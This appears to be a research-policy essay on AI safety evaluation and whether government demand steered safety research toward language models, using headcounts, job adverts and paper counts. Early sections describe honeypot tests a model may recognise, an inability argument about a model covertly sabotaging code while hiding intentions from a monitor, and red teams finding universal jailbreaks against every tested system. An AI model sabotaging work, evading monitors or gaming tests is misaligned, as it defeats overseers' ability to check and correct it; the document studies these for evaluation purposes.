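Testers can also set up a "honeypot", a situation in which a model seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. They learn something important if the model tries to do harm, but if it doesn't, it may be well aligned or may have recognized the test.

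Some harms are hard to test for. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse character. An official who asks only for measurable evidence will hear more about the insults than about the associations. The official could also miss slow political or economic changes, which no test of a single model would show.

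### Safety cases

Evaluators' most complete answer to these limits is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers already use safety cases in other industries. A test score is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, and the developer has to state the assumptions that connect the score to the conclusion.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains how to build an "inability argument", an argument that a model couldn't cause a given harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The developer works out how the harm could happen and charts the abilities it would require. The developer then writes tasks that test those abilities, runs them and estimates the chance that the model can do each one.

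To secretly sabotage its developer's code, a model might need to understand its situation, plan over many steps, write a flaw that reviewers would miss and hide its intentions from a monitor. If the model has a 50% chance of having each ability, and the four are independent, the chance that it has them all is about 6%. But a generally more capable model is likely to be better at all four, so the true figure could be close to 50%. The argument that a model can't commit sabotage because it lacks one of these abilities also fails if the analysis leaves out an easier route, or if the model can learn the missing skill while it works.

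A safety case won't remove these weaknesses, but it gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, as Anthropic's written claims did for METR. The inability argument that persuaded METR will get weaker as models improve. Developers will then need to show that their safeguards hold or that a model consistently does what they intend. The UK institute's directors say nobody yet knows how to ensure the latter.

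Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### One result, two policies

Two officials could accept the same measurement and want different laws, as a finding from the UK institute's trends report shows. The institute's red team looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, but that the team got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

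Suppose ministers are considering a law requiring developers to check users' identities before answering detailed questions about dangerous viruses. One official opposes it because safeguards are improving quickly without a law, while another supports it because every safeguard still fails.

Which of them is right depends partly on what attackers do with a jailbreak. Suppose 200 people want to misuse a model, and 199 of them would give up after an hour while one would keep trying all day. The old safeguard takes ten minutes to break and the new one takes six hours.

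| What the persistent attacker does | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method private | 200 get through | 1 gets through |
| Publishes the method | 200 get through | 200 get through, most of them after six hours |

The better safeguard stops 99.5% of the attackers in the first case but delays them until the evening in the second. More evidence could help, such as data on how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly developers block them.

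Officials who agreed about all that could still disagree about the law. If the law cost £100 million a year and the disaster it was meant to prevent would cost £100 billion, it would be worth having only if it cut the annual chance of the disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Estimating that reduction from the hours a red team spent on a jailbreak requires guessing how many people would try to make a virus and how many could manage the laboratory work. The institute published its findings without recommending a policy.

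## How far official demand steered safety research toward language models

Officials asked for measurements, and people who run experiments on language models could supply them. ChatGPT's release, rapid hiring at AI companies and the Bletchley summit all came within about a year, so the order of events doesn't show whether governments turned safety research towards language models.

### Channels of influence

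Pay is the most direct way a government can influence what researchers work on. The UK institute offers technical staff up to £145,000. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026 and found that 215 came from the institute.

The institute also offers access to unreleased models, often with their safeguards off. When Irving left Google DeepMind to join it, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the work he cared about seemed to need a developer's access. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that "a bad take", because he found much more room for independent research than he expected.

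The institute's free testing software, Inspect, makes it easier to start an experiment on a language model. Both the US centre and a group studying threatened species have used it. It probably saved them time, but there is no evidence that anyone changed fields because of it.

A government can also publish a list of problems it wants solved. The institute set up a team on safety cases soon after Irving arrived and later invited outsiders to collaborate on them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found modest growth in publications from 2021 to 2023 and a sharp rise from 2024. Of all the official priorities, this one best matches the timing of a research trend. But safety cases are structured arguments, and many papers about them involve no experiments, so the match is stronger evidence that officials can influence a topic than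 that they favour language models.

Training programmes prepare people for the jobs available. Joseph Bloom went through MATS, a research mentoring programme in Berkeley and London, and now leads the institute's Model Transparency team, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. That team's 2026 advert for a research scientist listed a safety mentoring programme as helpful experience. Staff from the institute, METR and Apollo also mentor MATS fellows, so these employers help train their future applicants.

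If official demand steered the field through these channels, technical headcount should have grown faster after November 2023 than before. We would also expect some researchers to have moved from other lines of work to language models, and topics on government risk lists, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, to have grown faster than other topics.

### Headcounts

The best headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, is poorly suited to detecting a change in 2023. Its growth model assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. It therefore counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 and Anthropic's 40 from 2021, although both teams surely grew later. The data are more useful for showing how many people worked in September 2025 at organisations founded in each year.

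| Year founded | Technical staff | Of these, at the UK institute, METR and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 110 | 0 |
| 2022 | 117 | 0 |
| 2023 | 136 | 100 |
| 2024 | 83 | 0 |
| 2025 (to September) | 24 | 0 |

The 2023 figure is the highest, and testing organisations account for most of it. But METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Counting its 31 people under 2022 instead gives 148 for 2022 and 105 for 2023, so the peak comes before any government institute existed. The last two rows are probably too low, because new organisations are small and easy to miss.

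The three testing organisations could still have raised the field's growth rate. Technical staff rose from about 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 26% a year. Without the 100 people at these organisations, growth would have been 19% a year. The long-run trend in the newer dataset is 21%, so the testers might explain why the field grew a little faster than usual. That reading is generous because it assumes that none of the 100 would otherwise have worked on AI safety. It also relies on the older estimate of 300 staff in 2022. The newer dataset implies 386, which would make growth 16% a year with the testers and 9% without them.

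Policy jobs seem to have grown much more. The same analysis estimates that non-technical staff rose from about 100 to 500 over those three years, and that growth sped up around 2023. The EU's AI Office accounts for 50 of the 500 and the UK institute for another 25.

Only 13 of the 604 people in this dataset work at theory organisations, meaning those classified under agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), theoretical safety research or provably safe AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten more until it ended its technical work in 2024, and the dataset now lists it as an advocacy group. There is no sign that demand for model testers caused that decision.

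### Where trained researchers went

MATS had trained 446 people by early 2026, so it should be a good place to look for researchers changing direction. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at a group of employers that includes the UK institute, METR, Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS doesn't give a number for each employer, so these figures don't show how many work at the UK institute or the outside evaluators.

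A 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni also provides little evidence. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The results by cohort have no column for government jobs. They also put 100% of the latest cohort at frontier AI companies and 94% at AI safety organisations, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding is wrong.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and about 120 received offers. On the track for experimental work, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5% of the total score and mathematics for 7%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects she had chosen. A physicist with a perfect research score but no experience close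 to those projects would therefore lose 20 points out of 100.

MATS has a separate track for theory, but its experimental track clearly favours people who already work with models. This matches what employers told MATS in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They strongly preferred "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. The employers in the sample included government bodies as well as AI companies and nonprofits, so officials contributed to this preference but were not its only source.

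Researchers have moved between theory and testing in both directions. Christiano moved from theory to testing when he joined the US institute, while Irving and Pfau moved toward theory when they left the UK institute to found Resolution, which combines theory with experiments.

### Job adverts

AI postings on the 80,000 Hours job board averaged 63 a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that they rose throughout 2023 and levelled off in 2024. Government and company jobs each briefly overtook nonprofit jobs in early 2024, when a burst of hiring after the Bletchley summit should have appeared. However, the overall rise had started months before the summit, and 80,000 Hours had become better at finding jobs to list.

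Zurek's data show who wanted people with both research and software engineering skills, the closest category to running experiments on models.

| Employer | All postings | Research and software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 111 |
| UK institute | 215 | 45 |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 43 |
| Universities | 229 | 23 |
| Others | 1,954 | 125 |
| Total | 3,654 | 362 |

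The UK institute asked for this combination in 21% of its postings, close to the AI companies' 17%, but the companies advertised about two and a half times as many of these jobs. Other public bodies advertised only 15 in three years, so the institute accounted for most of the government jobs of this kind that were advertised.

The number of job postings can differ from the number of jobs, because one advert can fill several jobs, an employer may advertise the same job twice, and the institute can appoint some people without advertising.

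### Papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Within safety, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of papers to 0.6%, while work on attacks, defences and threats rose from 18% to 60%. Because safety research grew so much overall, the approximate number of papers does not show the collapse in theory that these percentages suggest.

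| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 35 | 1,290 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |
| Attacks, defences and threats | 6 | 770 |

The amount of agent foundations research at these conferences stayed about the same while all the other research grew. Much of this kind of theory also appears on online forums, which Silva didn't count.

The growth in work on attacks and defences fits the government's interest in red teaming and safeguards, but it also fits companies' interest in stopping people from tricking their chatbots. Comparing 2020 with 2025 can't show whether the growth sped up after November 2023.

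Silva blames the official lists more directly, arguing that AI companies, government institutes and research nonprofits decide which risks deserve a benchmark, and that their choices shape which research can get funded and published. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, which most companies' safety frameworks also leave out. The lists needn't have caused this neglect, however. More than half of the papers focused on race appeared at three AI ethics conferences, and research on discrimination had its own venues before governments started testing frontier models. Silva also defined safety partly by the dangers that governments emphasise, including misuse, loss of control and help with weapons, so some of the match between research and official priorities comes from the definition.

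Other counts confirm the growth but weaken the case that governments started it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness grew faster than any other AI topics between 2020 and 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the number of safety papers had been rising since 2016 and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

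### What share of the jobs?

Estimating how many technical safety jobs the institutes and outside evaluators provide gives a rough upper limit on their direct effect. The table uses the headcounts and budgets given above, plus a guess for private evaluators that publish no staff numbers.

| Input | Date | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | September 2025 (low), 2026 (high) | 50 | 100 |
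| METR | 2026 (low), September 2025 (high) | 27 | 31 |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | 15 | 20 |
| US centre | September 2025 (low), 2026 budget (high) | 10 | 42 |
| Seven smaller countries' institutes | 2025 | 20 | 60 |
| Contractors for the EU's AI Office | 2026 | 4 | 20 |
| SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and others (a guess) | 2026 | 10 | 50 |
| **All testers (T)** | | **136** | **323** |
| Other technical safety staff (O) | September 2025 | 504 | 1,508 |

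The total for testers is consistent with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues that outside evaluation employs a few hundred people, including government staff.

The low figure for everyone else is 504, which is the 604 people in the 2025 headcount minus the 100 at the UK institute, METR and Apollo. The high figure, about 1,500, is less certain. It doubles 504 to 1,008 because one reader of the headcount argued from its repeated upward revisions that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. It also includes 500 people at AI companies who refine models after the models' initial training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts more than 500 such people as doing alignment work "in some sense", though many mainly make products more helpful.

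The testers' share of all technical safety jobs is T ÷ (T + O). It is lowest with few testers and many other staff:

136 ÷ (136 + 1,508) = 8%

It is highest with many testers and few other staff:

323 ÷ (323 + 504) = 39%

The midpoints give 19%, and the job adverts suggest a similar share. Public bodies posted 60 of the 362 adverts for research and software engineering, or 17%. The share rises to 28% if every nonprofit is included, which assumes they all tested models.

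About a fifth is therefore a reasonable guess, but governments aren't responsible for all of these jobs. METR is funded mainly by donations, and Apollo had chosen its subject before the British taskforce hired it. Counting only the national institutes and the AI Office's contractors gives 84 to 222 people, the midpoint of which is about 12% of the field. Some of them would have been testing language models for somebody else anyway.

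### Other explanations

AI companies probably did more than governments to steer safety research toward language models. In an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. At that rate, a team of 20 would grow to 180 in two years, more than the UK institute's whole technical staff. Companies also pay more and control access to the models.

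The models themselves became much more interesting to study. Nobody could test whether an AI agent would break into a company's network until agents could use a command line competently. Students can also afford to run experiments without government support. MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for computing. At $5 per million tokens, that would buy 2.4 billion tokens, enough for 24 full-length runs of the UK institute's hardest cyber test.

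Philanthropy could have built much of the testing field without official help. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of Apollo, and donors still provide most of METR's income. The turn to experiments had also begun before the institutes existed. The organisations founded in 2021 and 2022, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, employ more than 200 technical people.

Together, these explanations make it unlikely that governments caused the turn to language models. Governments more plausibly changed which experiments people ran on those models. For example, a company has less reason than the UK institute to build a 32-step cyberattack for comparing rival companies' models.

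Better data could test how far official demand steered safety research toward language models. 80,000 Hours could publish its adverts by month, employer and skill, which would show whether research engineering jobs rose first at public bodies or at companies. MATS could publish what its alumni worked on before the programme and exactly where they went afterwards. Researchers could also follow the 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project turned down and compare their later work with that of the 60 it funded. Because the fund favoured theory, this comparison would show whether public money can also pull people away from language models.

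Japan may provide another test. If its institute grows to 200 people, Japanese safety papers should move towards language models faster than papers from a similar country whose institute stays small.

All these counts miss some theoretical research. Arb Research, which compiled the 2025 review, admits that the review mostly covers work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. A mathematician who spends three years trying to define a goal precisely, without success, may not appear in any of the figures.

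### Language models and alignment

Research on language models only partly overlaps with research on alignment. When the UK institute measures how far a model gets through a simulated network, it learns how dangerous the model could be, but not how to make the model act as its developers intend. Apollo's work on covert actions belongs to both fields, because it tests language models and tries to make them more honest. The economists who applied mechanism design to AI did alignment research without running a model.

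Much of the official demand has been for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it may have added a lot to language-model research and little to alignment. How Irving divided his time at the institute gives some idea of the balance. At first he spent about 80% of it on safety cases. Later he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks.

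The institute's research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, falls between tests of hacking skill and alignment research. It was experimental and used language models. When it began, no developer had such defences in place, so researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. Irving writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

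### Did testing draw people away from harder problems?

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is one of the harshest critiques of evaluation. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. He argues that evaluations can reduce the risk only if a law stops companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that evaluators have taken attention and money away from efforts to pass one. He also argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the public, when companies should have to show that their work is safe. He thinks testing drew people away from political campaigning more than from alignment research.

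*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that much of the testing isn't required by law. Some readers replied that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get them passed. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists. The EU's code of practice supports that reply, but SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, so the criticism still holds for much of the testing.

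*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay by John Wentworth, who favours theoretical research, makes a criticism more directly about talent. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, Alice spends months on a hard problem, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob picks an easier problem, produces results and keeps his funding. Wentworth argues that the field fills with people like Bob as this pattern repeats. He blames funders, AI companies and recruitment through student clubs, and he wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics PhD graduate.

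He doesn't blame governments, but his argument applies to them fairly well. The UK institute pays grants by milestone, which suits Bob much better than Alice. But Alice gives up on the hard problem before she changes jobs, so testing may mostly attract people who were already stuck, which does less harm than drawing away people who were making progress.

One reader of the essay objected that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is just a sensible choice of solvable problems. This is hard to judge from outside, since a researcher with no results may be working on the most important problem in the field or may be stuck.

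Irving thinks testing bodies widen the field, because safety teams at AI companies have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and independent organisations could try others. There is also good evidence that testing brought in people who would probably never have joined an alignment group, though most came from outside machine learning, such as the security engineers who build cyber ranges and the biologists behind the laboratory trial with novices. MATS found that experience evaluating language models can help outsiders get safety research jobs at AI companies.

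Other research loses more when testing organizations hire senior researchers than when they hire junior ones. The employers MATS interviewed were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. If someone who could have supervised five theorists runs a testing team instead, theory may lose the work of six people. Junior researchers are much easier to replace, since MATS turns away about 2,080 of its 2,200 applicants in a single round. The critics' case is therefore strongest for a few senior people such as Christiano, and weaker for Irving, who kept publishing theory while he worked for the government.
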